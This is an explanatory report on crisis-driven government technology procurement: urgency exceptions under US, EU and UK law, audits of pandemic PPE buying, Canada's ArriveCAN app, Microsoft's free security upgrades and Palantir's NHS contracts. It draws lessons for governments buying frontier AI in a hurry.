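# What crisis-driven government technology procurement predicts about hasty AI adoption

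## What is emergency procurement, and how do governments buy AI?

Emergency procurement is government buying under legal exceptions that let officials shorten or skip normal steps, especially competition, when the need is urgent. Most procurement systems have such exceptions because a hospital short of oxygen, for example, can't wait four months for bids. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's volume on pandemic buying, gives the main aims of procurement rules as value for money, fair competition and integrity.

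Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the products companies build on them, such as chat assistants and AI agents. Agents answer questions but also take actions in other software, such as changing files or running code. Government purchases of frontier AI grew quickly from 2025 on. The best-known purchases were fast but did not rely on an emergency exception, so the buyers faced different legal requirements than they would have under one.

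### An ordinary purchase

Suppose a benefits agency wants software to read claim forms and flag the incomplete ones. Its staff first write a statement of need, which sets out what the software must do, how many forms it must process a day, and how many errors it may make. This helps them avoid buying a product just because a vendor offered it. US officials also research the market at this stage. Under rules proposed in June 2026, they would have to look first at what existing government-wide contracts offer, as the law firm Schwabe explains in *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*.

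The agency then opens the contract to competition. It publishes the requirement, suppliers bid, and officials score the bids against criteria they announced beforehand. Competition holds down the price and makes favouritism harder. Losing bidders also have money at stake and a legal right to challenge the award, so they may spot a defect long before an auditor does. These challenges can delay the purchase, and one before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, can take 100 days. A contract that goes to one supplier without competition is called a sole-source award, or in Britain a direct award.

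Before the software handles real claims, a senior official must grant it a security authorisation, a formal decision that it is safe enough to hold government data. For cloud services, US agencies use FedRAMP, a federal programme that reviews each service against common security controls so that many agencies can reuse the evidence. This step mostly protects claimants, who had no say in choosing the supplier and whose records would leak if the system were breached.

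In acceptance testing, the buyer checks that the product meets the statement of need before paying in full. The agency might run the software on a thousand old forms that its staff have already sorted by hand, and compare the results. A supplier's demonstration is a poor substitute because the supplier picks the forms.

The contract record holds the price, the terms, the reasons for choosing the supplier and every later change. This makes it harder to renegotiate the contract quietly or forget what was agreed. Part of the record is public. Under the proposed US rules, agencies would still have to post awards on SAM.gov, the federal contracting website, but National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) notes that announcing awards above $5.5 million would be optional.

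The last step is an audit by an agency's inspector general or by a national body such as the GAO or Britain's National Audit Office. Auditors look for waste and fraud, but how much they can find depends on the records kept during the earlier steps. If nobody wrote down the need, nobody can test the purchase against it, and an auditor two years later has no standard for judging the result.

### What urgency removes

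The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs federal purchasing in the United States and is being rewritten. In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains it, issued model deviations, interim text that agencies can adopt before formal rulemaking. Virtually all agencies adopted it, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Formal rulemaking began in June 2026. Ross Nodurft, who directs an industry group, wrote in FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026) that the council had published eight of twelve planned rules by 18 September, with comments on the latest four due a month later. Officials have meanwhile been working from the interim text.

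Part 6 of that text, in the council's *FAR Overhaul*, contains an exception for "unusual and compelling urgency". It lets an agency limit the number of suppliers it approaches when the government would otherwise suffer serious financial or other harm. Officials must still seek offers from as many sources as practicable, and they may not use their own lack of planning to justify the exception. A contract above the small-purchase threshold may last only as long as the agency needs to meet the urgent requirement and arrange a competitive replacement. It may not exceed one year, including options, unless the head of the agency finds exceptional circumstances.

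The one-year cap dates from a 2009 rule in the Federal Register. It works as a sunset clause, which ends a contract or power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. But the agency head can lift the cap and can approve further extensions later.

Officials normally write a justification before they award a contract without competition. In an urgent case, they may write it afterwards if doing it first would cause unreasonable delay. They also have 30 days from the award to publish it, instead of the usual 14, and need not publish it at all if that would create a security risk. More expensive contracts need approval from more senior officials. A contracting officer alone can approve up to $900,000, while a civilian contract above $90 million needs approval from the agency's senior procurement executive. Wiley reports that the June 2026 proposal would let contracting officers at the Defense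 Department, NASA and the Coast Guard approve sole-source awards of up to $10 million.

All of this concerns competition and when the related paperwork is due. *FAR Overhaul* Part 6 does not waive security authorisations or acceptance tests. When either is missing in an emergency purchase, officials have either waived it under a separate power or neglected to do it.

In an emergency, a government can also sign a contract before agreeing on a price. Under a letter contract, one form of what US officials call an undefinitised contract action, the supplier starts work at once and the two sides settle the price and terms later. The long-standing FAR rule called for a settlement within 180 days or before the supplier had finished 40 percent of the work, whichever came first. Until then, it normally capped the government's liability at half the estimated cost. This arrangement saves time, but the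 buyer has to negotiate after work has begun, when walking away would mean losing something it urgently needs. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* lists Part 16, which covers these contracts, so the details may change.

An other transaction agreement is a US contract form outside most ordinary procurement rules, meant mainly for research and prototypes. Officials do not have to show urgency to use one. The Defense Department likes the form because it attracts companies that will not accept standard federal clauses on accounting and intellectual property. The law requires competition only as far as practicable. If the department held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the same company can receive the production contract without another competition, so companies may only ever compete for a small trial.

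The European Union's counterpart to the American urgency exception is the negotiated procedure without prior publication. *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) allows a buyer to use it only as far as strictly necessary, when unforeseeable events create such extreme urgency that the buyer cannot meet the normal time limits, and when the buyer did not cause that urgency. *COVID-19*, by the law firm A&L Goodbody, quotes the European Commission as saying that the procedure has no publication requirement, time limit or minimum number of candidates. The Commission's pandemic guidance, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2020), told public buyers that they could buy within days or even hours.

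EU law limits who may use the emergency exception. The EU's Court of Justice reads it narrowly and expects a causal link between the unforeseen event and the urgency, according to A&L Goodbody. The purchase should only meet stop-gap needs until the buyer can arrange something more stable, according to Bevan Brittan's *European Commission communication on public procurement in the COVID-19 emergency situation*. Telles argued in *Extremely urgent public procurement under Directive 2014/24/EU and the COVID-19 pandemic* that even with Covid-19, some authorities would struggle to show that the crisis was unforeseeable and that they had not caused the urgency themselves, particularly where governments had centralised their pandemic buying. On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the three procurement directives with a single regulation, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes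 EU Public Procurement Act* (2026), but the EU's legislators must adopt it before it can take effect.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 has two routes for urgent purchases, and the government's *Guidance* on direct awards, updated in March 2026, explains both. The ordinary route covers "extreme and unavoidable urgency" that the authority did not cause and could not have foreseen, which is close to the EU test. Unexpected contamination on a building site might count, but letting an old contract run out without leaving time to replace it does not. The contract may cover only what the authority needs to cope with the urgency, and longer-term needs require a separate procurement.

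The other route, section 42, addresses the difficulty Telles raised. A minister can make regulations that allow direct awards when necessary to protect life, health, public order or public safety, even if the emergency was foreseen. The government expects to use this power rarely.

On both British routes, the authority must publish its reasons in a transparency notice before the award, although in extreme urgency it need not yet know who the supplier will be. This is stricter than the American rule, under which the public may not learn the reasons until a month after the award. British buyers using either route can skip the otherwise mandatory standstill, an eight-day pause before signature in which a rival can go to court.

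### Three kinds of haste

Governments hurry for different reasons, and the exceptions above fit only one of them well.

A *sudden shock* is an event such as a pandemic, a war or a cyberattack that creates a need nobody had scheduled. In 2020, British officials bought protective equipment in a world market where prices rose daily, if not hourly. Hallett found that the UK's governments spent about £14.9 billion on it and wasted almost £10 billion of that.

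A *fixed political deadline* is a date that a government has promised to meet and does not postpone when the work falls behind. The US health-insurance website HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013, a date officials had set by regulation the year before. Most early visitors could not complete an application.

In a *competitive rush*, the pressure comes from a rival. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Officials spoke of keeping an advantage over adversaries, and no disaster or statutory deadline required the department to act.

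A deadline that a government sets for itself is foreseeable and of its own making, so it should fail the British and European urgency tests. In the United States, it looks a lot like the lack of planning that Part 6 rules out as an excuse. A rival's progress doesn't fit these rules much better. Officials under either pressure therefore tend to use routes that are already quick, such as prototype agreements or orders under existing contracts. These routes can be as fast as emergency procurement, without a written urgency justification or a one-year cap.

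### How governments buy frontier AI

The most familiar arrangement is a licence per user, in which the agency pays a fixed monthly or yearly fee for each employee who may use a chat assistant. The bill is predictable, but the agency also pays for people who never log in. Many US licences come through OneGov, the General Services Administration's programme of government-wide price deals with technology suppliers, including AI developers. Some of those developers offered their assistants for a dollar or less per agency for the first year.

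The alternative is to pay by use, measured in tokens. A token is a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, about three-quarters of an English word on average. Developers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. If the rates are $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, summarising a 100,000-token case file in 1,000 tokens costs 50 cents for reading and 2.5 cents for writing. An AI agent that rereads the file at each of forty steps, and writes as much each time, costs $21, before any discount for repeated text. A budget officer who bases an estimate for an agent on the price of a chat assistant can therefore badly underestimate the cost. Paying by use may become easier to arrange. Nodurft wrote in FedScoop that the pending FAR rules would help agencies buy cloud computing by consumption.

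Many agencies get AI models through an existing contract with a large cloud company, or with a firm that resells its services, by ordering the model from the catalogue. This is quick because the competition rules in *FAR Overhaul* Part 6 do not apply again to an order under an existing umbrella contract, provided that the agency awarded that contract competitively and suppliers had a realistic chance to compete for what the order covers. A competition held before anyone sold such models may not meet that last condition. The arrangement also puts a company between the agency and the AI developer, so promises about data, outages or changes to the model have to pass through two contracts.

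Prototype agreements are the remaining route, and British law restricts them more tightly than American law does. A British authority may make a direct award for a prototype, but under the *Guidance* the contract must be limited to early design, development and testing, and cannot extend to commercial-scale supply.

Any of these arrangements can end in vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier is so expensive or disruptive that the buyer stays even on worse terms. The switching cost is everything the buyer must spend, redo or risk to change supplier, including moving data, retraining staff and repeating the security authorisation. British law lets an authority make a further direct award to its existing supplier where a different product would be incompatible and cause disproportionate technical difficulties, so a purchase made without competition can later become the legal ground for another.

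## What happens to oversight when governments buy in a hurry?

The checks on a government purchase depend on one another. If officials never agree on what a product must do, they can't measure whether it works. If they don't write down why they chose a supplier, nobody can later tell a sound choice from a favour. When they publish a contract months late, rival suppliers and journalists can't object in time to change anything, and by the time auditors review the purchase, the money has been spent.

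Emergency procurement relaxes the rules on competition but largely leaves in place the duties to keep records and publish contracts. When hospitals are waiting for supplies, hurried officials can easily put off or skip those duties without meaning to hide anything. Britain's pandemic buying in 2020 is an unusually well-documented example.

### Buying without knowing the need

Between January 2020 and June 2022, the UK's governments spent about £42.3 billion on protective equipment, ventilators and tests, according to Hallett. More than £25 billion of this went to the testing programme, NHS Test and Trace. The governments wasted almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion they spent on protective equipment. None of these goods were software, so the British findings are evidence of how officials buy under pressure, but provide little evidence of how rushed software fails.

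Officials couldn't specify how much equipment they needed, because nobody in central government knew how much hospitals already held or how fast they were using it. To be safe, they bought as if hospitals had none. Until May 2020 they had only models and estimates of demand, an approach that a Cabinet Office paper later called "projection guessing". Three new buying teams and the NHS's existing supply company each bought as much as they could, and two of the teams sometimes drove up prices by competing with each other. Hallett accepts that some surplus was hard to avoid and that too much equipment was better than too little. Part of the £10 billion was therefore spent to guard against running out, but it is hard to say how much without stock data.

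The buyers also struggled to judge quality because they had no adequate guide to the technical standards and usually couldn't inspect goods until they reached Britain. *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (National Audit Office, 2020) gives the Department of Health and Social Care's estimate at the time, which was that 0.5 percent of the items its new team had received had failed. The department did not finish its checks until June 2023. Hallett reports that it classed 3.86 billion items as not fit to pass on to users. By comparison, it bought 20.8 billion items between March and June 2020. The 0.5 percent and the 3.86 billion may not count the same failures, but only the 0.5 percent figure was available to anyone judging the purchases in 2020.

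### The High Priority Lane

In March 2020, officials set up a separate mailbox and team for offers of protective equipment that came through ministers, members of Parliament, senior officials and similar contacts. This route, first called the VIP Lane and later the High Priority Lane, ran until May. All other offers went into the ordinary queue, which was soon overwhelmed. Ministers had appealed to the public for offers, although Cabinet Office officials had warned them against it without a proper system for sorting the replies. About 25,000 offers arrived in roughly 15 weeks.

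Offers in both queues went through the same eight-stage process, but for those in the lane, officials applied less demanding criteria at the first sift, aimed to contact the supplier within 24 hours and assigned a caseworker who could help improve an incomplete offer. Speed was an advantage because prices were moving so fast that officials generally stopped treating an offer as credible after two weeks.

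The National Audit Office compared success rates in November 2020, and the Inquiry later obtained revised counts.

| Source | Suppliers in the lane | Of these, won contracts | Suppliers outside it | Of these, won contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office | 493 | 47 (9.5%) | 14,892 | 104 (0.7%) |
| Hallett | 430 | 54 (12.6%) | 15,194 | 160 (1.1%) |

On either count, a supplier in the lane was 12 to 14 times as likely to win a contract as one outside it. That alone doesn't prove unfairness, since the lane might have attracted better suppliers. Several officials who worked on the buying told the Inquiry that the lane did attract better suppliers, and its contracts did tend to be larger, making up 31 percent of the department's protective equipment contracts but 49 percent of the money.

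Hallett rejected this explanation. Nearly two-thirds of the people who referred successful suppliers had not checked them first. Only 11 percent of lane contracts were with manufacturers, compared with 28 percent of the others, so the lane relied more on middlemen. Its average prices were also higher, but this comparison is weak. It ignores differences in specification and date, and officials probably accepted many lane offers early, when they were paying more. The evidence on performance is stronger. By the end of its checks, the department had found quality problems in 21 of the lane's 117 contracts and in 19 of the roughly 260 others.

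The lane also took experienced buyers away from the main queue. An internal update in April 2020 recorded that VIP cases were getting in the way of more promising offers from large manufacturers. In 2022, more than a year and a half after the lane closed, the High Court ruled that it was unlawful because it breached the duty to treat offers equally.

### Missing reasons and late notices

When a government awards a contract directly, without competition, its written reasons are often the only evidence that the choice was sound. The National Audit Office examined 20 pandemic contracts and found several in which departments had not fully recorded why they used emergency procurement, why they chose the supplier or how they handled conflicts of interest. It picked contracts that already looked risky, so the sample can't show how common the problem was. Government internal auditors reviewed six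 protective equipment contracts and found similar gaps. In some cases they could not tell why a supplier with a low rating on background checks had won a contract.

Officials completed some of the paperwork after work had begun. On 21 July 2020, the Cabinet Office awarded a £3.2 million contract for support with buying protective equipment and backdated it to 14 March. The supplier had worked for four months without a formal contract that set out the job in full. Officials also awarded £1.5 billion of contracts to 71 suppliers before standardising their financial and company checks.

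British law still required departments to publish a notice within 30 days of each award. Hallett found that the health department missed that deadline for 504 of the 535 direct awards it made for protective equipment by 7 October 2020. Northern Ireland's purchasing body missed it for 7 of 48. In some cases officials published the notices only after campaigners filed freedom of information requests or threatened to sue. The High Court ruled in February 2021 that the health secretary had acted unlawfully by publishing late.

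The delay made the notices much less useful. A notice for a contract signed in mid-April was due by mid-May, while officials were still buying heavily. Across government, the contracts that departments published by November 2020 took an average of 92 days to appear. At that rate, the notice would have appeared in mid-July, but most of the buying had ended by June. A rival who could have supplied the same gowns for less would have learned the price too late to compete.

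### Checks inside government

The Treasury normally examines large spending plans before a department commits the money. In March 2020 its ministers had "deep discomfort" about a $20 million batch of equipment that nobody had properly checked, but approved it after hearing that only two weeks of stock remained. That July, a Cabinet Office minister complained that he had less than a day to approve more than £1 billion for testing laboratories, over three months after the need for testing had become obvious. Within the health department, two finance officials had to assess the value for money of almost every offer below £100 million, handling up to 11 in a day.

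By the winter the Treasury was refusing requests for retrospective approval, including £13 billion for protective equipment. The department had already spent the money, so the refusal could only result in the spending being recorded as irregular in its accounts.

Recovering money has also been slow. The health department's anti-fraud unit had ten staff and no effective strategy until June 2020. The department estimates that it lost £256 million to fraud in these purchases, and by December 2024 the unit had recovered about £63 million. The Inquiry struggled to reconstruct events because departments had to search several systems to answer its questions, and some of the data was disorganised or missing.

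### Canada's ArriveCAN app

ArriveCAN was an app that collected contact and health details from people entering Canada. The Canada Border Services Agency launched it on 29 April 2020, seven weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It replaced paper forms, and an earlier audit found that it gave health officials better information more quickly. The Auditor General of Canada's *Report 1—ArriveCAN* (2024) examines how the project was managed, and its first finding is that the project's cost is unknown.

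The auditors estimated that ArriveCAN cost C$59.5 million, but the agency's records were too poor for a precise figure. Of the contractors' invoices they tested, 18 percent lacked enough detail to show whether the work was for ArriveCAN or another project. Agency officials argued that C$12.2 million of the estimate might be unrelated to the app. The auditors traced that sum to ArriveCAN work orders and noted that officials had reported much of it to a parliamentary committee as ArriveCAN spending.

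Many of these gaps arose because there was no agreed specification. The border agency built the app for the Public Health Agency of Canada, and until July 2021 the two had no formal agreement about who was responsible for what. Each believed the other should set up the project's management, so the Public Health Agency never wrote objectives, a budget or a plan for handling risks. Many work orders did not describe the tasks or the expected product, and some amendments raised the maximum price without adding work. The border agency also approved time sheets that did not say what the contractor had done, so it had little basis for challenging a bill.

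Testing records were just as incomplete. The agency released 177 versions of the app by October 2022, of which 25 contained substantial changes. It had complete user testing results for three of those 25, incomplete results for ten and no evidence of user testing for the other 12. The auditors could not establish whether staff had skipped the tests or failed to record them. Either way, a version released in June 2022 wrongly told more than 10,000 travellers to quarantine for 14 days, although they had submitted their proof of vaccination.

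The auditors could not find out why the first contract went to a company called GC Strategies. The border agency awarded the contract without competition in April 2020, at an initial value of C$2.35 million. The agency told the auditors that the company had submitted a proposal, but they found only a proposal from a different firm. They also could not determine which official had made the final decision.

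Urgency only partly explains this. The Canadian government had told departments to focus on results during the pandemic, but it still required them to document their decisions. Its central purchasing department also challenged the border agency's plans and suggested either a competition lasting perhaps ten days or shorter contracts. The agency went ahead without competition. Four of its contracts took 12 to 63 days to award, and the auditors thought 63 days was enough time for some form of competition.

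When the agency finally held a competition in 2022 for a C$25 million contract, GC Strategies helped develop the requirements and was the only bidder. Officials compared its daily rates with those in its earlier contracts, which it had won without competition, so they had no independent evidence that the price was fair.

Parliament asked for the audit on 2 November 2022, a month after Canada dropped the health rules the app was built to enforce. The auditors reported in February 2024.

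### Australian contracts and American agreements

The Australian National Audit Office published a similar audit in September 2022. It examined nine technology purchases by the Digital Transformation Agency, which advised the rest of the government on digital projects. The agency had sound written rules, and its contracts, unlike many of the ArriveCAN work orders, generally set out what it expected from the supplier. But officials did not effectively monitor whether suppliers met those expectations. None of the nine purchases had a contract management plan or fully complied with the national procurement rules. The agency gave one contract to a supplier it had approached directly, and the contract's value grew from A$121,000 to almost A$5 million in two years. Officials amended the contract ten times, substantially changing the work, without adequately considering whether the larger job was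 good value.

The auditors accepted that the pace of the pandemic response had increased the risks, but an internal audit in 2019 had already found procurement problems that the agency had not fixed. The agency replied that all nine purchases had achieved their intended outcomes in an "unprecedented pandemic environment". That may be true, but the agency had kept few of the performance records that could confirm it. *DTA “partly effective” in ICT procurement reforms* (Pollock, 2025) reports on a follow-up audit that found the improvements had not yet taken hold. In the purchases ANAO sampled for that audit, only one of four decision-makers had completed a conflict-of-interest declaration.

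The U.S. departments of Defense, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security committed at least $12.5 billion to the pandemic response through other transaction agreements by March 2021. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) reports that $8.9 billion of this went to developing and making vaccines. The rest paid for medical research and other products and services, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021). This, too, is evidence about buying, but the Defense Department later used the same kind of agreement for its frontier AI prototypes.

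GAO's main concern was that outsiders could not trace the spending. Congress and the public could track these agreements only through the federal procurement database, where the departments had failed to label at least $1.6 billion of them as pandemic spending. The Defense Department had also recorded $7.2 billion under a single firm that manages a consortium, or group of contractors. The database entries did not show that this firm passed nearly all of the money to five pharmaceutical companies. In Wales, the published information on the largest protective equipment contract similarly named a Welsh broker but left out the Chinese supplier. In both cases, even records published on time could have misled the public about who was being paid.

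Officials credited the agreements with speeding up vaccine manufacturing, and GAO did not conclude that the departments had wasted the money. The government has since changed the database so it can list a consortium's members, but it has been less willing to track emergency spending as a category. The Defense Department called the Covid-19 response "very unique", and when officials from several departments discussed such tracking in February 2022, none saw a need for it. Congress may therefore find it just as hard to add up these agreements in the next emergency.

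### What officials said in their defence

British officials had a strong case for putting supply first. In the early months they had to pay inflated prices or go without, and Hallett concluded that they obtained equipment at the speed and scale the crisis required. To publish a contract notice, staff had to search emails and spreadsheets by hand, which took them away from buying. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the Inquiry that the approach was to "deal with any legal headaches later" because saving lives came first.

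Officials also had a reason for the High Priority Lane, which they saw as the less harmful option. Well-connected suppliers and the people who had referred them kept chasing the buying team for updates, and a separate team kept those calls away from the other buyers. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) attributes the lane to a lack of readiness "rather than ill-intention", and most of the Inquiry's 11 recommendations concern preparation.

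The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found no evidence of corruption by ministers or officials in "final contracting decisions", according to its *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026), but it did find favourable treatment at earlier stages. Of the 36 people whose referrals to the lane led to contracts, 15 had links to the governing Conservative Party, although officials also handled referrals from opposition politicians. The Inquiry is withholding its chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro, until any criminal proceedings have ended.

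The emergency also becomes a weaker defence as time passes. Hallett thought late publication was understandable at first but less so as the months passed. In January 2021, ten months into the emergency, the Treasury minister responsible for spending was still complaining about last-minute and retrospective requests. Until February 2022, nearly two years after the launch, ArriveCAN's managers released new versions of the app without any documented approval that it met the requirements.

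Poor records also hurt honest officials, because someone who chose the best available supplier in April 2020 but wrote nothing down has no good way to prove it now. The National Audit Office found that ministers had properly declared their interests in the cases it examined, and it saw no evidence that they had influenced the awards. But it worked from incomplete files, as the Inquiry later did.

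## How does an emergency purchase become lasting dependence on one supplier?

The law is meant to keep emergency contracts short, but buyers tend to keep using the software after the contract ends, because by then their data, staff and routines depend on it.

The supplier has often been trying to sell the product for years before the crisis. In normal times a budget office asks why the agency needs it, particularly if the agency already pays for something similar. A crisis removes that resistance, since officials worry more about acting too late than about overspending. The supplier then offers the product free or for a token price. Procurement rules mostly govern spending, so an agency that spends almost nothing can often accept without holding a competition.

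Next, the supplier's engineers connect the product to the agency's data and train its staff, and other teams build their own reports and procedures on it. The agency drops older products that do the same job, because paying for both looks wasteful. When the free period ends and the supplier asks for the full price, the agency no longer has an older product to return to.

Each of these steps can be sensible by itself. A security product protects nobody until someone installs it and teaches people to use it, but that work also makes the product expensive to remove.

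### The switching-cost rule

A buyer that looks only at cost will stay with its current supplier as long as switching would cost more than it would save over the new contract. If the current supplier charges P a year, a rival charges R a year for an equally good product, and the new contract lasts T years, the buyer stays when (P − R) × T is less than the switching cost, S.

Suppose an agency has used a security product free for a year, and a rival would supply an equally good one for $4 million a year. The figures in this example are invented.

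| What the agency must pay for if it switches | Invented cost |
|---|---|
| Moving data and rebuilding connections | $3 million |
| Retraining staff | $2 million |
| Repeating the security authorisation | $1 million |
| Running both products during the changeover | $3 million |
| Total switching cost | $9 million |

Suppose switching suppliers would cost an agency $9 million, and a rival charges $4 million a year. Under a three-year contract, the current supplier can charge up to $3 million a year more than the rival before switching saves the agency money. At $6.5 million a year, the agency pays $7.5 million extra over the three years, which is less than the cost of switching, so it stays. At $7.5 million a year, the extra comes to $10.5 million, and the agency should switch.

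The supplier gives up $4 million in the free year but can collect $7.5 million above the rival's price over the next three. If the agency had compared the two products at the start, it would have had to install and learn either one, so the supplier could not have charged more than the rival's $4 million a year. The agency pays $19.5 million over the four years, compared with $16 million if it had bought from the rival at the start.

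The supplier can also charge more per year when the contract is short. If the agency renews for only one year, it weighs that year's extra price against the whole $9 million, so the supplier could ask for almost $13 million. On a five-year contract, the supplier could ask for no more than $5.8 million a year. A run of short extensions can therefore cost more than a long contract, unless the agency uses the time to prepare to leave. Officials may also stay with the supplier when switching would save money, because they would take the blame for a failed changeover.

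### Microsoft's White House Offer

In late 2020, investigators discovered that Russian state hackers had stolen data from US federal agencies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration. The hackers had tampered with software made by SolarWinds, the company the breach is named after. They also exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product, and ProPublica found that a Microsoft engineer had warned about it for years.

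Microsoft sold its software to agencies in tiers. Many federal employees had a licence called the G3, which lacked security features that might have alerted them to the intrusion. The G5 included those features, but its retail price was nearly 60 percent higher. Microsoft had pushed the G5 for years with little success, partly because agencies already bought similar tools from other companies.

After the breach, some members of Congress accused Microsoft of charging extra for basic security. Microsoft responded by offering a free one-year trial of one tool, but fewer agencies accepted than the company had hoped. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, told ProPublica that agencies may not use even a free product, because installing it and retraining staff is so much trouble.

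The White House then asked Microsoft for an initiative to announce at a cybersecurity summit in August 2021. Officials wanted Microsoft to add its advanced security tools to the government's existing licences. Microsoft would not give the tools away permanently, but it agreed to let agencies use the G5's security features free for up to a year. At the summit, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. Microsoft staff called the package the White House Offer.

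This time Microsoft also sent consultants to install the upgrades and train employees. One proposal gave the consultants government desks and phones and access to federal networks. Former salespeople said this work was meant to make the upgrades "sticky". They also said a vice president had asked for forecasts of which customers would be paying for the G5 once the offer ended. Microsoft replied that forecasting is a normal part of business.

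Salespeople advised agencies to save money by dropping competing security products, which the G5 had made redundant. Sondhi said one upgrade could typically displace half a dozen vendors or more. Executives at two rivals, Trellix and Proofpoint, told ProPublica their companies had lost federal business. Agencies also had less reason to invite future bids for security tools, since the bundle covered most of what they needed.

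Defense Department agreements came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023. According to the former salespeople, every customer in the department that had accepted the offer, including all the military branches, then began paying for the G5. Many civilian agencies did the same. Microsoft's sales staff expected the upgrades to bring in more revenue from Azure, the company's cloud platform, which charges by use.

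No agency needed an emergency exception for any of this. Microsoft provided the consultants under written agreements for free services and treated the licences as a 100 percent discount on existing contracts. Several lawyers doubted this was proper. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, said the free services let the government bypass a competition and locked it into Microsoft for later ones. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought the free licences might break the federal ban on accepting gifts from companies that want government business, though he knew of no case that had applied the ban this way. Christopher Sagers, who teaches antitrust law, said Microsoft might have unlawfully excluded its competitors.

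Microsoft changed its account of how it had checked whether the deal raised antitrust concerns. It first told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the deal. Tim Wu, the presidential adviser involved, said he had taken part only in a short phone call and had no power to approve anything. Microsoft then said it had never asked for formal approval.

Microsoft says its "sole goal" was to meet an urgent government request while hostile states were attacking federal agencies. It points out that the offer was costly, that it had no guarantee of renewals and that agencies were free to use other vendors. It believes customers kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors but would not name them.

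Much of the evidence about Microsoft's intentions comes from former employees who spoke anonymously, and Sondhi now works for Trellix. The terms of the offer are better established because Microsoft confirmed them. The breach was sudden, but Microsoft was still pitching the offer to the Department of Veterans Affairs in June 2022, about a year and a half later, and an agency could have held a competition in that time. ProPublica has since compared the offer with the 2025 deals that gave agencies AI assistants for a dollar or less.

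### Palantir and the NHS

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, was courting NHS leaders before the pandemic. On 14 January 2020 it demonstrated its software in San Francisco to a group that included five NHS experts, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021). Two months later Palantir had an emergency contract, and its Foundry software was running the NHS Covid-19 Data Store, which pooled health data to help officials manage the pandemic. Computer Weekly's *Privacy campaigners hail legal victory over Hancock and Palantir* gives the fee as £1.

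In December 2020, the NHS gave Palantir a two-year, £23 million contract to continue work on the NHS Covid-19 Data Store. It used G-Cloud 11, a government catalogue of cloud services that does not require buyers to publish a tender (Digital Health, *Palantir’s contract ‘won’t be extended without public consultation’*, 2021). Campaigners said the government had promised an open competition. Officials had blacked out parts of the contract that dealt with authorised users, according to Digital Health's *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020).

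The news site openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove challenged Palantir's NHS contract in court. In March 2021 Foxglove announced that the government had promised not to extend the contract beyond Covid-19 without consulting the public. But in ITPro's *Gov 'forced into major U-turn' on NHS deal with Palantir*, an official spokesperson called the legal claim "completely spurious" and said the campaigners had dropped it because they had no case.

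For the next stage, NHS England did hold an open competition, which took more than 15 months. The contract was for a Federated Data Platform to connect information, such as waiting lists, bed numbers and operating theatre schedules, that hospitals keep in separate systems. A consortium led by Palantir won in November 2023. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years, but NHS England's *Contract explainer* says the NHS committed only to the first three, ending in March 2027. It could then extend the contract three times, first by two years and then by one year each time.

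It is hard to know how much the pandemic work helped Palantir win. Any eligible supplier could bid, and several assessors scored the bids against set criteria. But Palantir had by then worked with NHS data for more than three years, which could have helped it write a better bid than its rivals. The emergency contract may therefore have given Palantir an advantage even if the competition was fair.

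NHS England argues that its contract with Palantir guards against lock-in. NHS England can export its data at any time, and the contract sets out how to move to another supplier. It also owns the tools its staff build and the "canonical data model", a standard way of recording things such as dates and medical terms. Palantir keeps the rights to its Foundry software but may not use NHS data to develop products or train AI. In June 2026, health minister Preet Kaur Gill told the Health and Social Care Committee that the NHS was "not locked into Palantir" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). She pointed out that the government had already left other Palantir contracts, including one for its Homes for Ukraine scheme.

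Matt Hennessy, who runs data and analytics for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told the same hearing that the platform was like a bank vault that comes with tools. An NHS body that changes supplier can take its data, he said, but must leave behind some of the tools it built with. He agreed that the NHS bodies most at risk of lock-in were those that previously had little technology. More experienced regions tend to assemble systems from separate parts, which they can replace one at a time.

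### The 2026 extension

In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) urged ministers to end the contract after its first three years. The committee called Palantir's role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to Reuters' *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness* (2026).

Ministers had until December 2026 to give notice. At the June hearing, the NHS's chief digital officer, Rob Thompson, said that an exit could take one to three years and that the NHS would have to stop improving the platform while the replacement caught up. He also said officials could work out the risks of a changeover only after choosing the new supplier, so the NHS had to decide whether to stay before it knew S in the switching-cost rule.

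A government review had concluded by early November that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). On 16 November, health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir would stay for two more years. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) gives the end date as March 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) quotes Frith calling the extension "a bridge, not the destination". He said that a new competition would start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months, but did not say whether Palantir could bid.

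On that timetable, a competition that starts in July 2027 will end in January 2029, two months before the contract does, and one that starts in October will end after the contract. If the changeover then takes a year or more, the NHS will still need Palantir's help after March 2029.

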